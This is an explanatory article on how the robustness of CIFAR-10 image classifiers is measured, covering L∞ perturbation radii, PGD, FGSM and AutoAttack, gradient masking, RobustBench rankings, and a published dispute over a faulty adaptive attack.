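# Projected gradient attacks and large L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10: what robust accuracy measures and where it misleads

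## What do CIFAR-10 robustness tests perturb, and by how much?

The most common robustness test for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list, uses a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10 and allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but anyone who can inspect a network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example, and they call a network robust if it still labels pictures correctly when someone deliberately tries to construct such examples.

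### The images and the classifier

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew them from a larger collection of tiny images. There are 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Every image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to change in each image.

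The classifier turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1, about 2.3 when all ten classes have equal probability, and grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

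*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) poses the mathematical problem of finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every colour value within its valid range. Most later tests instead fix the size of the change in advance and check whether any change of that size causes an error.

### Three ways to measure a change

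Write δ for the list of 3,072 changes, one per colour value. Three measures of its size, called norms, are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, with each image's 3,072 colour values as coordinates. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm.

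With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2, and 12 for L1, the figure that *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) gives for conventional L1 attacks. These numbers are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96, far beyond the other two limits. But an L2 radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the colour range, which the L∞ limit forbids. Spread evenly over the whole image, the L2 radius allows a change of a little over two steps of 1/255 per value, and the L1 radius allows about one.

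Under the L∞ norm, an attack may change each colour value in an image by up to ε, independently of the others, as long as the value stays between zero and full brightness. The allowed set is therefore a box around the image. Papers often write "pixel" when they mean colour value, but the limit applies to red, green and blue separately. At ε = 8/255, a single pixel may gain 8 steps of red and lose 8 of blue.

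The same radius can be written as 8 (steps), 8/255 (a fraction of the range) or 0.031 (the same fraction as a decimal). The table converts the most important radii and shows the range each allows around a mid-grey colour value of 128.

| Radius in steps | Fraction of the colour range | What 128 may become | Share of the range within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 120 to 136 | 6% |
| 16 | 0.063 | 112 to 144 | 13% |
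| 25.5 | 0.1 | 102.5 to 153.5 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.125 | 96 to 160 | 25% |
| 127.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 255 | practically all |

### Robust accuracy

A limit on the change is one part of what security researchers call a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label, can change the image only within the L∞ box, and knows the complete network, including all its parameters. Researchers call this level of knowledge white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming it with a rule from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not always true.

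Given a threat model, one can say exactly what the test is supposed to measure. For n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier whose answer for an image x is f(x),

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every allowed}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right at every point of the box around the image, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. At radius 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. As the radius grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level, because each larger box contains all the smaller ones.

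This is a much harsher standard than accuracy under random noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference using a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the n weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out. If all the weights have equal magnitude, it typically shifts the score by εm√n, or about 1.7m, which is about 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen, and a one-step attack based on this idea fooled every kind of network they tried.

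Nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every image in the box. Even counting only whole-number pixel values, the box of radius 8 around a mid-toned image contains $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is computationally intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. Because an attack can miss an error, the resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

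### Adversarial training and the choice of 8/255

The method that has done most to raise these scores is adversarial training, which means training the network on images that an attack has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

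Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, and the expectation is an average over images and labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the change within the box that most increases the current network's loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization, finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate. A short attack alters each batch of training images, the trainer updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch, and the next attack targets the updated network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with the common ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

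The formula doesn't specify ε, and researchers never derived a value for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image discards them. But their experiments used much larger perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white, they used an ε of 0.25 and argued that people could still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, and their one-step attack raised a network's error rate to 87.15%. They had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, which changes the unit, so this 0.1 does not simply equal 25.5 steps of raw colour.

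Mądry and colleagues wrote that the allowed set of perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, but they gave no argument for their CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% and 3.5%. The group also ran a public contest, the *cifar10 challenge*, to attack one of their models with changes of at most 8.0; its first entries date from December 2017. By the time Croce and colleagues surveyed the field, researchers routinely tested new L∞ attacks on the Mądry group's published models. A new attack on a model can be compared with earlier ones only at the same radius, which probably did more to settle the convention than any argument about perception. *SORA* (2026) still adopts 8/255 for CIFAR-10,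 citing previous work as the reason.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, formalised the convention by fixing the CIFAR-10 radius at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. It tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The organisers run the test themselves rather than rely on developers' reported figures. If anybody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking uses the lower score.

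To enter the ranking, a model must generally respond to small changes in the input, so that an attack has a gradient to follow. It must also return the same output each time for the same image, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run but leave the model barely more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the ranking, but they prefer that to a ranking full of inflated scores. An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers may keep private. Without the copy, they list the entry provisionally and mark it as unverified.

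In the ranking that Croce and colleagues distribute with the benchmark's software, an ordinary network is last, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues is first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 632 without any perturbation and another 1,997 under attack, which leaves 7,371 that it still classifies correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The lower-score rule can decide which network ranks first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 75.28% for the second-place network under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but the ranking lists 73.10%.

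The 98 robust models that Bunzel collected for this setting average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, about 12 points higher, so robustness reduces clean accuracy. But some of that gap comes from the robust models using older or smaller networks. Bunzel finds a gap of 7.59 points when comparing them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

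### The label inside the box

The test counts a prediction that differs from the original label as an error only because it assumes that label is correct everywhere in the box. Croce and colleagues take their radii from the literature, on the understanding that the true label stays the same throughout the allowed set. Carlini and colleagues likewise trace the definition of an adversarial example to the assumption that small changes do not change the true class. *SORA* gives two reasons for keeping the radius small: the change should be imperceptible, and it should not alter the true label. Robust accuracy depends on the second condition, which is weaker because a horse under visible speckle is still a horse.

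The L∞ norm isn't defined by what people see, so whether a given radius meets either demand has to be tested, and the answer can differ between kinds of image. RobustBench halves the radius to 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and *SORA* cuts it to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue.

At a large enough radius, an attack can change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the colour range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally sized classes cannot exceed 10%. Labels may stop being correct at much smaller radii. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label images that AutoAttack had altered within the standard 8/255 to fool their best network, and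 they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly one in ten of them.

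## How does projected gradient descent search for errors, and what does its score measure?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a photograph and changes all 3,072 colour values in small steps, moving each value in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. After each step, it undoes any part of the change that takes a value outside its allowed range. If the classifier then gives a wrong label, the attack has found an error.

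### One run of the attack

A run on one image goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value, so that the run starts somewhere inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. One pass forward through the network and one pass back produce the whole list.
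3. Replace each number by its sign, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is exactly 0).
4. Move each colour value by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
5. If a value is now more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
6. If a value has left the range of valid colours, put it back at 0 or 255.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a set number of times.

As a formula, with x for the original image, y for its correct label and $x^{(t)}$ for the image after t steps,

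$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π stands for both the projection and the clipping to valid colours. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It comes from treating the problem as minimising the negative of the loss.

Suppose a pixel's red value is 100, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2. The attack can move the value anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the first two steps move it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection limits it to 108. It stays there while the gradient is positive and drops to 106 if the sign flips. An original value of 250 could rise only to 255, because clipping stops it before the projection does. The image's other 3,071 values move at the same time as the first value and change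 its gradient, so the attack recomputes the gradient after every step.

### The sign, and the one-step attack

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly a weighted sum:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $g_i$, the gradient for colour value i, acts as the weight in a weighted sum. Under the L∞ limit, the attacker gains most by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Moving a colour value with a tiny gradient contributes little, but it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an L2 limit it would, so the best change is proportional to the gradient, and values with small gradients barely move.

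This is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. With ε = 8, a red value of 100 goes straight to 92 or 108. FGSM takes little compute, but it works well only if the gradient at the original image stays reasonably accurate all the way to the edge of the L∞ box.

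FGSM, which takes a single step, often misses errors that PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty PGD steps of 2/255. They also trained a network on FGSM images alone. It classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 0.0%. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack in a test, and point out that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the near-linearity of networks, not to measure robustness.

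### Why the score is an upper bound

An error that PGD finds proves that the classifier fails on that test image under the definition of robust accuracy, however the attacker found the error. Anyone can verify it by checking that no colour value differs from the original by more than ε and running the classifier on the altered image.

A failed search does little to show that an image is robust, because twenty steps from each of ten random starts try only about 200 points in a box far too large to check in full. PGD may therefore miss many of the images that some perturbation in the box would break. If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 clean images right and PGD breaks 4,000 of those, its score is 50%, and its robust accuracy is 50% or lower. Running another attack can lower the score but not raise it, provided the tester counts an image as lost when any of the attacks breaks it. Because the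 score is only an upper bound, a model that scores 60% under a weak attack may well be less robust than one that scores 55% under a strong attack.

A certified bound is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of images for which a mathematical proof shows that no perturbation in the box changes the answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cite a case where this bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. One MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a radius of 0.3, and their attacks left it at 93.96%, so at most 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Such agreement is unusual. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs generally work only for networks designed with the proof in mind, and that the best uncertified defences often have far higher estimated robustness. A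 proof also covers only the images it was computed for.

### How many steps, and how many starts?

More steps usually make PGD stronger, but how much stronger varies widely between networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into features, at an L∞ radius of 0.375/255. Going from 10 to 100 steps, with five restarts each, lowered the accuracy of one encoder, a ViT-B/16, by 27.7 points. The same architecture trained with another method, DINO, lost only 1.7 points. A ten-step attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order, because it overestimates the robustness of some much more than others.

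Beyond some point, extra steps add nothing. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observe that with a fixed step size the next image depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an image it has already visited will repeat the same loop for ever. This often happens at the edge of the box. For example, if the nearest error lies just outside the box, a step towards it overshoots along the edge, the projection pulls the image back, the next step overshoots the other way, and the attack alternates between two points.

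Doldo and colleagues stop the run as soon as an image repeats. After that, the run would only revisit earlier images, so the score is exactly what the full run would give. They tested this at the standard radius on three robust CIFAR-10 networks, with a step size of ε/4 and a maximum of 1,000 steps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under PGD | Median steps on images PGD broke | Median steps on images that withstood it | Steps saved |
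|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 62.01% | 3 | 442 | 46% |
| XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 3 | 40 | 95% |
| R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 3 | 33 | 96% |

For the last two networks, 1,000 steps of PGD typically produce a few dozen different images before the images start to repeat. This doesn't hold for every network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, early stopping saved more than 95% of the steps for two networks and less than 2% for two others. On ImageNet, it saved around 90% for four networks and 42% for a fifth.

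The saved steps can be used for restarts, which run the attack again from another random point and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts matter most for robustly trained models because they widen the search. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at a radius of 0.3, using twenty starts instead of one lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%. The effect appears to be smaller on CIFAR-10. When Doldo and colleagues restarted from a new random point after every loop, within a total of 500 steps, the three scores in the table fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

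Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final images were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with a much higher loss than PGD does. Their evidence covers only the networks they examined, and they acknowledged that it cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

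Some researchers have looked for further information in the attack's path, such as how fast the loss rises or how much the gradient turns between steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with two copies of a small network, one adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under 20-step PGD with three restarts at radius 0.2, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%, yet their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the first network and in quite different ones for the second, at least early in the run, so steady gradients did not indicate robustness either. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks better.

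The comparison is weak because Durgule recorded the loss curves at radius 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar curves. The results also come from one small network and one dataset, so they support little beyond the safer conclusion that loss curves at one radius don't show what happens at twice that radius.

### Settings at large radii

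PGD can move a colour value by at most the number of steps times the step size, so ten steps of 2/255 can move it at most 20/255. At the standard radius of 8/255, the allowed range is 16/255 wide, and the attack can cross all of it. At a radius of 32/255, the range is 64/255 wide, and the same attack cannot get from the centre to the edge.

| Radius | Width of the box | Farthest that ten steps of 2/255 get from the original | Steps of 2/255 needed to cross the box | Travel of ten steps of ε/4 |
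|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 (the edge) | 8 | 20/255 |
| 16/255 | 32/255 | 16/255 (the edge) | 16 | 40/255 |
| 32/255 | 64/255 | 20/255 | 32 | 80/255 |
| 64/255 | 128/255 | 20/255 | 64 | 160/255 |

The third column assumes a run that starts at the original image. Once the radius exceeds 20/255, the projection has no effect on such a run. The run produces the same altered images, and hence the same accuracy, at 24/255, 32/255 and 64/255, so a plot of accuracy against radius goes flat. A reader could mistake the flat stretch for robustness. The accuracy measured at 32/255 is still a correct upper bound on robust accuracy at that radius, but the attack has searched only the box of radius 20/255.

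A random start doesn't fix this. Suppose the radius is 32/255 and the gradient pushes a colour value upward at all ten steps. The value reaches the upper limit only if it started within 20/255 of that limit, which happens 31% of the time. In 19% of cases, it starts so low that it finishes below its original value. On average, it ends about 17/255 above the original value, less than the 20/255 it would have reached by starting there.

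The remedy is to scale the step size with the radius. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 models over a range of radii using 20 steps of 0.15ε, so the attack could always travel three times the radius. (They used PGD without the random start, which they found to perform about the same.) The same problem occurs with classifiers of network traffic, where *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that ten-step PGD with small steps was weaker than FGSM and overtook it only when the step size reached 0.05. That paper recommends setting the step size to the radius divided by the number of steps. This looks too small, because the attack can then reach the edge from the centre only if no gradient sign ever flips, and it can never cross from one side to the other.

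An attack can cover the distance and still search poorly, because a gradient describes the loss near one point, and a larger box contains more points where that description is wrong. Mądry and colleagues observed that the perturbations PGD finds align less with the gradient at the original image as the radius grows. At radius 32/255, a step of ε/4 is 8/255, which is the whole standard radius. So a test at a large radius probably needs more steps as well as longer ones, and shortening the steps towards the end would help. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't break any more images.

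### Which loss to climb

PGD normally tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, and this can fail because of rounding. When the classifier gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the loss is extremely close to 0. A small gradient can still move a colour value, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the gradient can round to exactly 0, and then its sign is 0 and the colour value doesn't move.

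Multiplying all ten class scores by a large constant produces this effect without making a model more robust. It leaves every answer the same but pushes the winning probability towards 1. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network, by Atzmon and colleagues, whose scores were already that large. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy but only 41.16% under an attack on a different loss. Dividing its scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding errors that exist.

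One alternative is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs, so raising it aims straight at the attacker's goal, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

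Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change DLR. When the classifier is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, attacks on the undivided margin were up to 21 points weaker and at most 5 points stronger than attacks on DLR.

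### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to choose any of these settings. Its core is Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the run. The first step is 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 whether to halve the step size. It halves it if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous change, which smooths the path.

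All of these step sizes are multiples of ε, so Auto-PGD can move as far relative to ε at 32/255 as at 8/255. It also takes short steps late in the run, which is impossible with a fixed step size of ε/4.

The full test consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and any wrong label as its goal.
- Auto-PGD on a version of DLR that aims at one particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10 it tries all nine, with 100 steps each.
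- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), again aimed at each of the nine wrong classes. It uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change fits within the radius.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Aiming at specific classes made the DLR attack stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, sometimes by more than ten points. Using different attacks also matters, because each one performs badly on some models. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. Across all the models tested, the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on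 some model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. It found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with drops of more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the PGD result had been fairly close to AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is still commonly used. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it at several L∞ radii.

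Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD's adaptive step size is an improvement. In their tests, Auto-PGD reduced the Carmon2019 network's accuracy to 69.35%, using the cross-entropy loss and 500 steps per image spread over five starts. Plain PGD, with a fixed step size and at most 500 steps, reduced it to 62.02%. Plain PGD was also clearly stronger on XCiT-L12, but about a point weaker on R18_ddpm. However, Croce and Hein's earlier Auto-PGD attack on the Carmon2019 network, at the same radius and with the same loss, reduced accuracy to 61.74% in only 100 steps. Five times as many steps should not make an attack seven points weaker, so a difference in set-up probably explains most of the gap. The complete AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 59.53%, about 2.5 points below fixed-step PGD's best result in 1,000 steps.

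## How can one tell that a high score comes from a failed attack?

A high score under attack may come from a weak attack instead of a robust model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Developers have repeatedly published defences that withstood their own attacks, and other groups have then adjusted those attacks and reduced the accuracy to almost nothing. Some warning signs appear in the published results, and the clearest appear at radii far too large for any classifier to withstand.

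### How gradients become useless

The CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues is one case of gradient masking, because its class scores were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in networks trained to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble beside a name on a ballot. For one test mark, a network gave the class "mark" a score of 49.2 and the class "no mark" a score of −48.6. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The smaller probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but that was too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which returned 0 for it and 1 for the other.

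The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the probabilities minus the correct answer, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this result through the earlier layers to get each pixel's gradient, so those gradients are also 0 and the attack does not move. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 gave the second class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was enough for a usable gradient.

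Mahmood and colleagues tried PGD on 1,000 clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, using a ResNet-20 trained only on such bubbles, and the first gradient was exactly 0 every time. The network had no added defence, but ordinary training on an easy task had made it extremely confident. A random start doesn't reliably fix this, because the gradient can still be 0 at later steps.

Randomness can also mask gradients. Some defences add noise to an image or shift it by a few pixels before classifying it, with a new random draw each time. The gradient then depends on the draw, so a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. An attacker can compute the gradient for many draws and follow the average, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

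Other models contain an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same and occasionally makes it jump, so the slope is 0 almost everywhere. But a rounded number is close to the original, so an attacker can apply the rounding exactly on the forward pass and compute the gradient on the backward pass as if the rounding had changed nothing. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for processing steps whose output resembles their input.

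Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly. They ran 100 steps of PGD using a smoothed gradient estimated from 20,000 small perturbations of the image, which reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, and that training alone would have left it more robust than this. They found the same pattern in several defences. If the attack used in training cannot find errors, the model does not learn to resist a stronger attack.

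That network was one of thirteen published defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but these were too weak or targeted the wrong part of it. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used only known techniques. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That may not hold for much longer, since *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that language models working alone could break up to 21% of the real defences in its collection. Those were models from early 2025, which were far weaker than current ones.

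### Tests that a working attack should pass

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several tests that need no knowledge of how a defence works. A larger radius must never raise a model's accuracy. Multi-step attacks should do better than single-step ones. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that uses only the classifier's outputs, and testers should compare the two image by image. If a gradient-free attack causes errors on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

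Random perturbations are an even simpler comparison. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 per image, and if any of them causes an error that PGD missed, PGD needs improvement. A tester can also attack a similar network that lacks the defence and test the resulting images on the defended one. This can work without the defended model's gradients because adversarial examples often cause errors in several networks.

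For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random draw and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack is probably faulty. This test matters because the gradient-free attacks that expose other kinds of masking often fail on randomised models too.

Finally, accuracy should fall to random guessing at a high enough radius, and to zero when the attacker has no limit. Carlini and colleagues expected accuracy on CIFAR-10 to reach random guessing quite early as the radius grows, because they judged that noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most of the images unrecognisable.

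A failed test shows that something is wrong with the attack, but passing every test does not prove that the attack is good. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass them all, and that the Mądry group's adversarially trained models, among the strongest of the time, do not pass them all.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the standard radius. The model used no adversarial training, which almost every other robust model relies on. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 result was then roughly five points above the previous best.

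Their model copies each image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to the copies, and stacks them into a single input. It then takes class predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack that changes the final answer from dog to car often leaves the predictions of earlier layers at dog. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores, and then takes a middling score for each class (the third-highest, in the released code). This is meant to stop an attacker from deciding the outcome by fooling one layer completely.

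Another reason to take the result seriously was that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan let an attack change an image without a limit, the changes looked like the target class instead of noise. Adversarially trained models often behave this way, and it suggested that the attack could follow the model's gradients.

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published a rebuttal with an adaptive attack that reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. Fort could not reproduce this result and found the cause in their code (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort, 2025). The attack ran PGD up to 20 times. Each run kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but every run after the first started from the previous run's output instead of the original photograph. A red value of 100 could therefore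 reach 108 in the first run, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. In Fort's replication, the largest change from the original was 8/255 after one run, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty runs could change a value by up to 160/255.

Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Their group then corrected the attack and combined its results with those of Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who had been testing the same defence separately. For the new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they trained models with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, this time at a true 8/255.

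| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy of the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
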